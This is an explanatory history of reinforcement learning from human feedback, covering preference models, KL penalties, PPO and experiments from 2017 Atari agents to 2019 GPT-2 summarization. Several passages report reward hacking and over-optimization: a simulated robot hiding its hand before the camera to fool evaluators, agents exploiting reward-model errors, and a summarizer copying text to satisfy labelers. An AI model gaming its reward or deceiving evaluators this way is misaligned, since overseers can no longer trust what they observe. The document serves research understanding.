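# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: its development from Atari games in 2017 to ChatGPT in 2022

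## How a model is trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a computer model on people's judgments of which of its outputs is better. It suits tasks where people know a good result when they see one but cannot easily write down what makes it good, such as summarizing a text or answering a question helpfully. People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the model in training then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Five and a half years separate the method's first use with modern neural networks from its best-known product:

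- June 2017: Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots.
- September 2019: Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a language model from the company OpenAI.
- September 2020: Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts.
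- March 2022: Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows written instructions.
- During 2022: other laboratories published assistants of their own, among them Anthropic's assistant and DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow, all on the reading list in Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*.
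- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a launch covered in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

The basic procedure changed little between 2017 and 2022. Ouyang and colleagues describe their method as following the 2019 and 2020 papers, and OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

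Researchers may still have lacked a necessary idea after 2017. The base models, which are language models trained only on raw text, may have been too weak for feedback to bring out much. The laboratories may have run the human labeling badly, so that their models learned the wrong things. Or the technique may have been ready for some time, but no company had chosen to offer it to the public. These explanations overlap, but the evidence for each would differ. If ideas were the limit, for instance, the formulas of 2022 should differ noticeably from those of 2017.

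### Policy, reward and base model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, takes actions and receives a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-reward actions more probable. In an Atari game, the policy chooses moves based on screen images, and the game score can serve as the reward. A language model can also be a policy. Its input is a prompt, its actions are tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 50,000), and it receives one reward, when the text is complete.

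Most tasks don't come with a score. A programmer can try to write one, with mixed results. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the Atari work, reports that the team spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated robot do a backflip. The robot flipped, but less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human judgments, which took a person less than an hour to give.

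People would be far too slow to score every attempt a model makes during training. In the 2019 language experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, each policy made 2 million attempts, with at most 60,000 human labels. A reward model, which is a network that learns from the labels, therefore scores every attempt in the labelers' place.

The language-model cases all begin with a base model, trained only to predict the next token of a large text corpus. The model has learned a lot about language, but its training does not favor a helpful continuation over a merely likely one. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to imitate example answers, usually written by people. This partly solves the problem, but Stiennon and colleagues explain that imitation training treats inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym as the same sort of error, and that it teaches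 the model to copy bad examples along with good ones.

RLHF comes in at this point. Ouyang and colleagues lay out the sequence that became standard:

1. Labelers (people paid to write, compare or rate outputs) write example answers to a set of prompts, and the base model goes through supervised fine-tuning on them.
2. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to each prompt, labelers rank the answers, and a reward model learns from the rankings.
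3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model until its answers score well on the reward model.

Steps 2 and 3 can then repeat with answers from the improved policy. The 2017 agents had no step 1 and began by acting at random.

Collection methods differ in when people label the outputs. In online collection, people label outputs of the current policy while it trains, and the system repeatedly refits the reward model. In batched collection, people label large sets of outputs between training runs. In offline collection, all the labels are for outputs of the starting model, and none are added later. The 2020 paper uses "offline" for batched collection, which can cause confusion with the 2019 paper. A common measure of label quality is the agreement rate, which is how often two people choose the same output. Random guessing gives 50% agreement with two options and 25% with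 four, so an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many options the labelers had.

### From comparisons to scores

Ziegler and colleagues had labelers score outputs in an early version but gave this up. Two good labelers would use the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing outputs. Having labelers choose between two outputs avoids much of this trouble, though a choice would seem to carry less information than a score out of ten. The training algorithm also needs a number for each output, so the choices have to be converted into numbers.

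That something is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and makes the probability that a person prefers A to B depend only on the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives the right-hand form, which is the logistic function of the reward difference, written σ(r(A) − r(B)). When the rewards are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, 88% for a difference of 2, and 95% for a difference of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo rating system in chess, which estimates the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their points.

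The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction, so a reward of 1.3 means nothing by itself, and researchers set the zero point wherever it is convenient. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of human-written summaries.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is

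loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. Suppose the reward model currently puts A one point above B. If the labeler chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeler chose B, it is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and the correction to the gap is 2.7 times as strong. The model learns most from the choices it expected least. If many people judge the same pair and 73% of them choose A, the pushes in the two directions balance at a gap of exactly 1.

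For language tasks, the reward model is a copy of the language model with a different last layer. The original layer predicts the next token, while the new one outputs a single number as the text's score. The reward model can therefore score texts that no labeler has seen, which is its main purpose but also causes the problem described below.

The formula varies only slightly between cases. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted reward over a clip of one or two seconds. To allow for human carelessness, they assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, which caps any predicted probability at 95%. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four texts, so the denominator has four terms. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs.

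### The price of drifting away

The policy does not simply maximize r. In the language-model cases at OpenAI it maximizes

R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y the output, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to that output, and ρ(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave it. The constant β sets the price of departing from the starting model. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and so the subtracted term goes by the name of KL penalty.

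Suppose the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B for the same prompt, which means it predicts a 73% preference for A. Suppose also that training has left B's probability unchanged and raised A's until its log ratio is 10. With β at 0.05, the penalty on A is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. This removes half of A's lead, so training still favors making A more probable. These numbers are realistic, since Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.03 for one summarization task and 0.1 for another. A log ratio of 10 means the policy has become about 22,000 times as likely to write exactly that answer, but over 24 tokens, the length of their shorter samples, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

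Where would it end? The same paper gives the policy that maximizes R if training runs to completion:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

At that point the penalty cancels every difference in reward. It would cancel A's one-point lead when A's log ratio exceeded B's by 1/0.05 = 20, which means that A's ratio was nearly 500 million times B's. Actual runs can stop well before this, and on a test task with a known reward the 2019 policies still fell noticeably short of the optimum after 2 million attempts. The formula also shows how RLHF depends on its base model, since the ideal policy only reweights the answers that the starting model could already give. It can never produce an answer outside that set, and an answer that the starting model would practically never give needs an enormous reward to appear.

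The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. In the 2019 style tasks, where labelers judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. Without any penalty, the policy in the test task wrote strings like "easily easily easily!", which received high scores.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added another term to the objective, γ log π(x) averaged over ordinary text from the original training corpus. This term rewards the policy for still predicting the next token well, and was used to recover performance lost on standard language benchmarks.

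### Proximal policy optimization

What remains is the algorithm that changes the policy. The language-model cases at OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, published a month after the Atari paper. PPO lets the policy produce a batch of outputs and estimates for each action its advantage, which is how much better things went than expected. (A further network, the value function, supplies the expectation.) It then takes several small steps that make actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. The danger is overdoing it, because the batch came from the old policy and says less and less about the new one as the two diverge. So PPO tracks the ratio between an action's new and old probability, and counts each action as

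min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage)

Once a good action has become 20% more probable, the objective gives no incentive to raise its probability further in that round. For a bad action, the incentive to lower its probability stops at 20% less. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) compared variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at this 20% limit averaged 0.82. With no limit, the average was −0.39, worse than not training at all, though a single task made the average negative. Newer work, such as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), still starts from the clipped objective.

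PPO's clipping limits how far the policy moves in one update, while the KL penalty penalizes its total distance from the starting model, even if it got there gradually.

### Over-optimization

A reward model estimates human preferences from a limited number of comparisons, so it misjudges some outputs. Training pushes the policy toward high-scoring outputs, including those the reward model overrates. Over-optimization occurs when the policy is trained so hard against the reward model that its score keeps rising while people's actual preference for its outputs falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

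Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and had labelers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved under light optimization but got worse as optimization increased, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

Tracing the whole curve this way takes a great many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by putting a large reward model in the place of the human, training smaller reward models on its choices, and reading off the "true" score as the policy trained against the small ones. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that under reinforcement learning the true score follows

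true score = d (a − b log d)

with a and b fitted to each setup. The score climbs, peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and declines from there. More comparisons and larger reward models gave better true scores, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat guessing.

Gao and colleagues found that, in their setup, the KL penalty had no advantage over stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without the penalty. This can be reconciled with the gibberish of 2019, because a policy trained long enough without the penalty will end up producing nonsense, and stopping sooner is one way to prevent that. Gao and colleagues add that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

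*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) puts the attainable gain at roughly the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the permitted KL divergence, whichever is smaller. The rule closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and again had a large model in the human's place. In its simplest form, it implies that going from 5,000 comparisons to 60,000 raises the ceiling by only about 14%. If that carries over to people, the number of labels is unlikely to be what limited RLHF, at least past the first few thousand. The quality of the labels may still have mattered, because the simulated labelers made either no errors or well-behaved random ones, while real labelers can all be wrong in the same direction.

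When people misjudge a model's behavior, the reward model can predict their judgments perfectly and still reward the wrong behavior. In 2017, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so OpenAI's evaluators thought it was grasping the object. Five years later, OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and partly to "well-known over-optimization issues", in which a model learns to exploit errors in the reward model.

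### Preference learning before 2017

Many of these methods were old by June 2017. The formula dates from 1952, and Stiennon and colleagues trace their way of modeling rewards to "learning to rank", research that had long used people's clicks to order search results. Researchers had also already used human judgments in reinforcement learning. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, a person scored an agent's actions as it went along, and the system learned a reward model from the scores. In papers from 2011 to 2014, Akrour and colleagues learned from people's preferences between whole runs of an agent's behavior. Wilson and colleagues (2012) used comparisons of short stretches of behavior, which are nearly the same as the comparisons people later made for the Atari agents.

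Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's, but that the earlier systems handled simpler tasks. TAMER worked in much simpler settings, where an agent could learn the desired behavior fairly quickly. Akrour's tasks either had four degrees of freedom or were small and discrete, and the reward was a weighted sum of features that the researchers had coded by hand. Wilson's method also relied on hand-coded features, and its "human" feedback was simulated. Hand-coding works if researchers can list in advance everything that might matter about a behavior. That is feasible for a pole balancing on a cart, but it is close to hopeless for the pixels of an Atari screen, and nobody would know where to begin with a paragraph of English.

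The 2017 paper replaced the features with a deep neural network that learns its own. It also showed people clips of a second or two, where Akrour had shown entire runs, and gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. These were real advances, though mostly in scale. The later additions date from about the same time. PPO appeared in July 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues credit the KL penalty to work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues from 2017 and 2019.

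By the end of 2017, most of the ideas behind ChatGPT's training had been published across several papers, so the case that ideas were the main bottleneck starts out weak. Someone still had to find out that these ideas work together on text, though. A reward model for text also has to be able to interpret text before it can learn what people like in it, so the 2019 team built theirs from the language model itself, GPT-2, which did not exist until that year.

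## Atari games and simulated robots, 2017

Christiano and colleagues ran most of their experiments on tasks that agents could learn without human feedback, because Atari games keep score and the simulated robots came with reward functions that other researchers had written. The team trained the agents on comparisons alone, hiding the scores and rewards, which it then used to measure how much of each task the agents had learned. Later work on text could not be checked this way because it had no built-in score.

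The team covered the on-screen score in Atari games with a black rectangle so that the agent couldn't see it. Games and simulations also tend to restart when the player dies or the robot falls over. An agent could learn from the restarts alone that falling is bad, so the team removed those signals too.

Most of the authors worked at OpenAI or at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognize good behavior but not demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. The method also had to work with people who knew nothing about machine learning and take little of their time.

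### Three processes at once

The system consists of three processes that run side by side, without waiting for one another:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of short video clips from the policy's behavior and sends them to a labeler, who chooses the better one.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons gathered so far, and its latest version supplies the rewards in process 1.

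Human feedback was collected online, so the reward kept changing while the policy trained. The team therefore chose algorithms that could work despite these changes. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, for the robots.

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The labeler can pick a clip, declare a tie, or answer "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs marked "can't tell". The two clips usually start from different situations, which makes the choice harder to interpret. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* had avoided this by comparing runs that began in the same state, but that requires a system that researchers can reset to any state. Christiano and colleagues instead told labelers to judge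 only what happened in the clip, not how the agent got into that situation.

With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The team chose the shortest length at which this happened.

In the Atari runs, 500 of the 5,500 comparisons showed the untrained agent, and the labeling rate fell as training went on. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that the agent's recent behavior carried enough weight.

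The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The policy received the average of their normalized scores. The system also used the ensemble to select pairs of clips for labeling. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three networks disagreed most. For example, if they estimated the chance that a person prefers the left clip at 20%, 50% and 90%, the pair would go to a labeler, since at least two of the networks must be wrong. If all three estimated 50%, people probably had no clear preference between the clips, so a label would be less useful.

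To allow for careless answers, the team assumed a 10% chance that the labeler chose at random. This amounts to an error rate of 5%, because half of random answers are correct.

### Results against the hidden score

Labelers received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and a short guide to good and bad behavior. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and a whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For comparison, the team ran the same training with a simulated labeler that always preferred the clip with more true reward. They also ran ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward.

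On the eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behavior that usually leads to reward. Human comparisons were typically between half as effective as simulated ones and equally effective. They were more effective than simulated ones on a four-legged robot called Ant, where labelers were instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The evidence is weaker than it looks because each human result comes from a single run, and one author labeled two of the eight tasks for lack of time.

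Results on the seven Atari games were mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or nearly matched agents trained on the true score. In Seaquest and Qbert they came close but learned more slowly, and in SpaceInvaders and Breakout they improved a great deal without catching up. Training on 5,500 human comparisons usually gave similar or slightly worse results than training on simulated ones. In Qbert the human-trained agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In *Learning through human feedback*, a DeepMind blog post on the same work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) listed both Qbert and Breakout as complete failures, a harsher assessment of Breakout than the paper's.

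In the racing game Enduro, however, the agent trained on human feedback beat the one trained on the game score. An agent that moves at random almost never overtakes another car, so it learns almost nothing from the score. The labelers instead rewarded any progress toward overtaking. But the score-trained agent was a weak baseline, since another standard algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), reached comparable results from the score alone.

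In the Atari games, training on human labels often worked only as well as training on 40% fewer simulated labels, although the difference in results was modest in most games. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests three possible causes: mistakes in labeling, inconsistency between labelers who worked on the same run, and irregular working hours, which bunched the labels around a few stages of training. It adds that a better system for outsourcing the work might fix the last two.

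The team also trained three behaviors for which no reward function existed, including the backflip. In the other two, a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to stay level with other cars, although changes in the background confused it. The team members gave this feedback themselves and judged the results from videos. The demonstrations show that the method can teach something new, but they are little evidence of whether untrained labelers could have taught these behaviors.

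### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one by one, using simulated labels, to find out which mattered. Choosing pairs by disagreement did not clearly help, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Using clips clearly helped on the robot tasks, where comparing single frames would have needed many more labels for the same result. On those tasks, where the size of rewards varies a lot, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from exact scores. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

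The most instructive test was offline collection, in which every label came from the beginning of training. In Pong this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it returned the ball in the same pattern indefinitely. The labels were all correct, because the simulated labeler makes no mistakes, but they covered only a beginner's play. A beginner at Pong loses points constantly and hardly ever scores, so a reward model trained only on such play probably learns much more about losing than about winning. As the policy improves, it reaches situations where the reward model's predictions are unreliable, and it then trains on those predictions.

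"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concluded that human feedback generally has to be given during training. That is a broad conclusion to draw from games and simulated robots, where a policy starts out random and ends up in situations entirely unlike those it started in. A model that starts closer to the desired behavior needs to change less.

### Twenty-five dollars of computing, thirty-six of labor

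"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated the cost of training one Atari agent in a footnote. A rented machine with 16 processors and a graphics card cost about $700 a month, and training took about a day, so the computing cost roughly $25. Five thousand comparisons took a person about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The paper concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. Its figures give this some support, since using a tenth of the labels would have only roughly halved the total, from $61 to about $29.

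The $36 estimate assumes that each judgment takes a few seconds. If each took a minute, the same 5,000 comparisons would cost about $600, far more than the computing. Leike and two colleagues, all co-authors of the paper, wrote in their blog post that several hundred to several thousand pairs was still too many for real-world problems. The conference version by Christiano and colleagues includes neither the cost estimate nor the remark about diminishing returns. Still, $36 is too little to hold back a technique for five years, so labor was not the obstacle on tasks this easy to judge.

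The reward model reduced how much of the agent's behavior people had to judge. Labelers in the Atari runs saw at most 275,000 of an agent's 50 million steps, a little over half a percent, though the conference abstract by Christiano and colleagues gives the share as about 0.1%. They described their advance over earlier work as one of scale. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had needed only a couple of dozen rankings, but on far smaller problems: rocking a car out of a valley and a simulated course of cancer treatment.

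### Adding demonstrations

An agent that starts with a random policy may never do anything worth comparing. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room full of hazards before earning any points, and a labeler has little basis for choosing between two clips of an agent dying near the entrance. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, got around this by starting with demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, and the agent learned to imitate them before the cycle of clips and comparisons began. The later language-model recipe follows the same order, with supervised fine-tuning before the reward model.

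The team tested nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, about nine hours of work at their labelers' pace. With only about 1,000 comparisons, the agents outperformed pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Pong and Enduro they played better than the human expert, which imitation alone could not have achieved. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in the exploration games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

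Those figures come mostly from simulated labelers. Human labelers did about as well in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, while the 10% assumption allows for mistakes in 5%. When the team added errors at the human rate to simulated labels, results got much worse only in Montezuma's Revenge.

Much of the remaining gap arose because the labelers wanted something other than a high score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't penalize dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could benefit from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. The same habit of rewarding apparent progress had helped in Enduro a year earlier.

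Even a labeler who cared only about points would give the same answer for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100, so the reward model can learn the size of the difference only indirectly, from other pairs. For some games this may have been costly. Agents with access to the true score reached 106,000 points in Hero and 12,400 in Seaquest, while those that learned from demonstrations and comparisons reached 35,000 and 500. (The comparison flatters the true score, which those agents received at every step.)

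Ibarz and colleagues simplified the method by dropping the ensemble, because choosing pairs by disagreement was no better than choosing at random and slowed down the updates. In the human experiments, labelers went through a new set of clips about every six hours, so they did not have to be present throughout training.

The team also tested what happened when labeling stopped altogether. They froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Even with a reward model that was already trained, the new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed, as in the over-optimization that Stiennon and colleagues later measured in summaries. The frozen model had learned from one agent's behavior, and the new agent found other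 behavior that the model overrated. When labelers were still at work, such behavior did not last, because they could mark it down as soon as it became common. The Pong result of 2017 could have been due simply to training on clips of beginners' play, but the frozen models failed even with data from a whole successful run.

### Simulated tasks and untrained agents

None of this work was close to a product. An Atari agent cost only $61, but the game already had a score to train with, and there was no demand for the agent.

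The first obstacle was the amount of practice the agents needed. Fifty million steps of an Atari game come to nearly 39 days of continuous play. According to OpenAI, the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. A simulator runs much faster than real time, and crashes in it do no damage. A real robot would need the full 70 hours and would fall repeatedly.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned such obstacles into a research agenda. Their plan was to extend the method, which they called reward modeling, from games to real tasks such as answering email or writing software. It rests on two assumptions: that a model can learn what a user wants accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. They listed five challenges:

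- The amount of feedback a task requires may be too expensive.
- The reward model may be unreliable in situations unlike those in its training data.
- The agent may exploit errors in the reward model.
- Some outcomes are unacceptable even once, such as a robot injuring someone or an assistant sending an email that it should never have written.
- The agent may fail to learn the right behavior even from a correct reward model.

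Their first remedy for several of these problems was to have people label behavior during training. For work that people cannot easily judge, they proposed recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the labeler. For example, someone judging a machine-written novel could get help from agents that summarize the plot and check the grammar. These were proposals, and the experimental evidence behind the agenda still came largely from games and simulations.

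The other obstacle was that every agent began with no knowledge. The 2017 policies started with random actions, and even the agents that imitated an expert first had to learn to interpret the screen. Several thousand comparisons taught an agent one skill in one game, and training for the next game started from scratch. Ibarz and colleagues tried building the reward model on vision layers already trained on small photographs, which helped slightly in a few games. Photographs may be too unlike Atari screens, in which case pretraining on material closer to the task would help more.

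Leike and colleagues suggested that agents with broad experience of the world might need much less feedback. Such an agent might already have concepts like cooperation and fairness, so people would only have to point to the right ones instead of teaching them from scratch. They proposed pretraining on the huge amount of existing video and prose, which contains a lot of information about human intentions. They had no experiment to support this, and they cautioned that a model that does not generalize the way people do may solve a task in surprising or unwanted ways, which more labels alone may not fix.

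## GPT-2 trained with live labelers, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had already learned a great deal about English from web pages, so training with human feedback started from much more knowledge than it had with the game-playing agents. Several research groups had already tried human feedback on weaker language systems, and their results help show what GPT-2 added.

### Feedback on weaker language systems

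In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues at Facebook trained a bot to answer questions about films by choosing from a list of candidate answers. It first learned from 1,000 questions with known answers. Crowd workers then wrote replies to its answers to 10,000 more, such as "Yep! That's when it came out." By learning to predict these replies and to repeat its own correct answers, the bot improved its accuracy from 33% to 44%. In simulations, updating the bot after every few answers worked about as well as updating it after a large batch.

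Feedback from ordinary users was much less reliable. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied 148,000 star ratings that eBay shoppers had given to Spanish translations of product titles. The ratings had no correlation with those of three bilingual experts, who barely agreed with one another either, and training on the shoppers' ratings did not significantly improve the translations. Some shoppers may have been rating the product or its picture rather than the translation. Search behavior was more useful, and quality improved when the team rewarded translations that reused the words of a shopper's own search.

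More careful ratings did help. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), university students judged 800 translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated them on a five-point scale and fourteen compared them in pairs. The team fitted one reward model to the ratings and another to the comparisons, and trained a translation system against each. The system's score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings and to 27.8 with the comparisons. Training on human translations of the talks could have added up to 7 points.

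Ratings did better in the translation study, but Ziegler and colleagues gave up on them. The two findings are compatible because the translation team rescaled each student's ratings to remove personal habits, such as never giving a five, and collected all the ratings on a fixed set of translations, while OpenAI's labelers judged a model that kept changing.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, tried to avoid asking people for judgments. They let people chat with more than 40 bots, collected 14,232 exchanges, and calculated rewards mostly from how people reacted, for example with cheerful words, laughter or long replies. Bots also earned reward for asking questions. Without a KL penalty, one bot asked a question in every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit with near-nonsense.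 With the penalty, the bots became polite and cheerful, but the best of them averaged only 2.6 out of 7 for quality. People reacted more warmly to the trained bots than to the original model, but did not rate their quality higher.

The work closest to OpenAI's appeared in the same month. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) fitted a reward model to crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. Researchers usually trained summarizers to score well on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. But the raters judged fewer than half of the summaries that ROUGE rated as good to be good. The best learned reward model read the text with BERT, a pretrained language network from Google, and its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings. No reward model without BERT exceeded 0.40. In a small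 test with 20 articles, readers preferred summaries from the system trained on the learned reward for 75% of the articles and those from the system trained on ROUGE for 15%. Feedback only changed which sentences the system selected, and a separate network, trained by imitation, rephrased them.

By 2019, researchers had combined human judgments of text with reward models, KL penalties and pretrained models for reading text, though not all in one system. None of these groups had used a large general-purpose language model as the policy.

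### Teaching GPT-2 a style

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, provided the labels. For each query, a labeler read one text and four outputs, then picked the best output. Showing four outputs makes better use of a labeler's time than showing two, because reading the original text can take most of the effort.

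In the two style tasks, the model received a short passage from a book and continued it for up to 24 tokens. For one task the labelers chose the most positive and happy continuation, and for the other the most vividly descriptive. Three labelers then voted on continuations of each of 1,024 new passages. The model trained on 5,000 choices per task beat the untrained one 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices hardly improved the results, as the 5,000-choice model still won 48% of comparisons against the 20,000-choice model for happiness and 47% for description.

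The team also tested whether it needed human feedback for a quality as simple as happiness. It trained another policy on the scores of a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices in 77% of passages. Product reviews are presumably a poor guide to what makes a moment in a novel happy.

Offline collection, which had failed in Pong, worked about as well as online collection here. Models trained offline won 50% of comparisons with models trained online for happiness and 48% for description. This is probably because GPT-2 could already write happy and descriptive sentences, so labelers only had to show it which ones they wanted. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a language model can learn to recognize positive and negative sentiment from very few labeled examples. Among these cases, this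 is the first sign that a stronger base model needs less feedback to learn a task.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduced the style results with nearly identical learning curves, although it had to replace parts of OpenAI's dataset that were corrupted or lost. OpenAI's public code covers only offline data collection, so outsiders could not use it to rerun the online system that the company had used for summaries.

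### Summaries that copied

Summarization was a much harder test. The model read up to 500 tokens of either a Reddit post from the TL;DR dataset or a news article from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, then wrote a summary of up to 75 tokens. Both datasets include human-written summaries. The main models each learned from 60,000 labeler choices collected during training.

Labelers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. However, the model copied most of its sentences whole from the source text, 71% of them for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The table combines figures from the paper with those in OpenAI's blog post on the same work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 texts from each dataset.

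| Training of GPT-2 | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Feedback only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

A sentence copied from an article usually stays true, while the models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences into false statements. The team had told labelers to reject summaries that included information missing from the text, but had not told them to mark down copying, so copying was an easy way to satisfy the instructions.

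However, accuracy cannot explain why the model beat the human writers. The researchers read the reference summaries and found them accurate, and better at conveying the overall message. The labelers also preferred the first three sentences of the text, simply copied, to the reference summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. Those three sentences even beat the trained model's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. People who consistently prefer the first three sentences of a rambling Reddit post to its author's own summary are probably not judging how well each one sums up the post.

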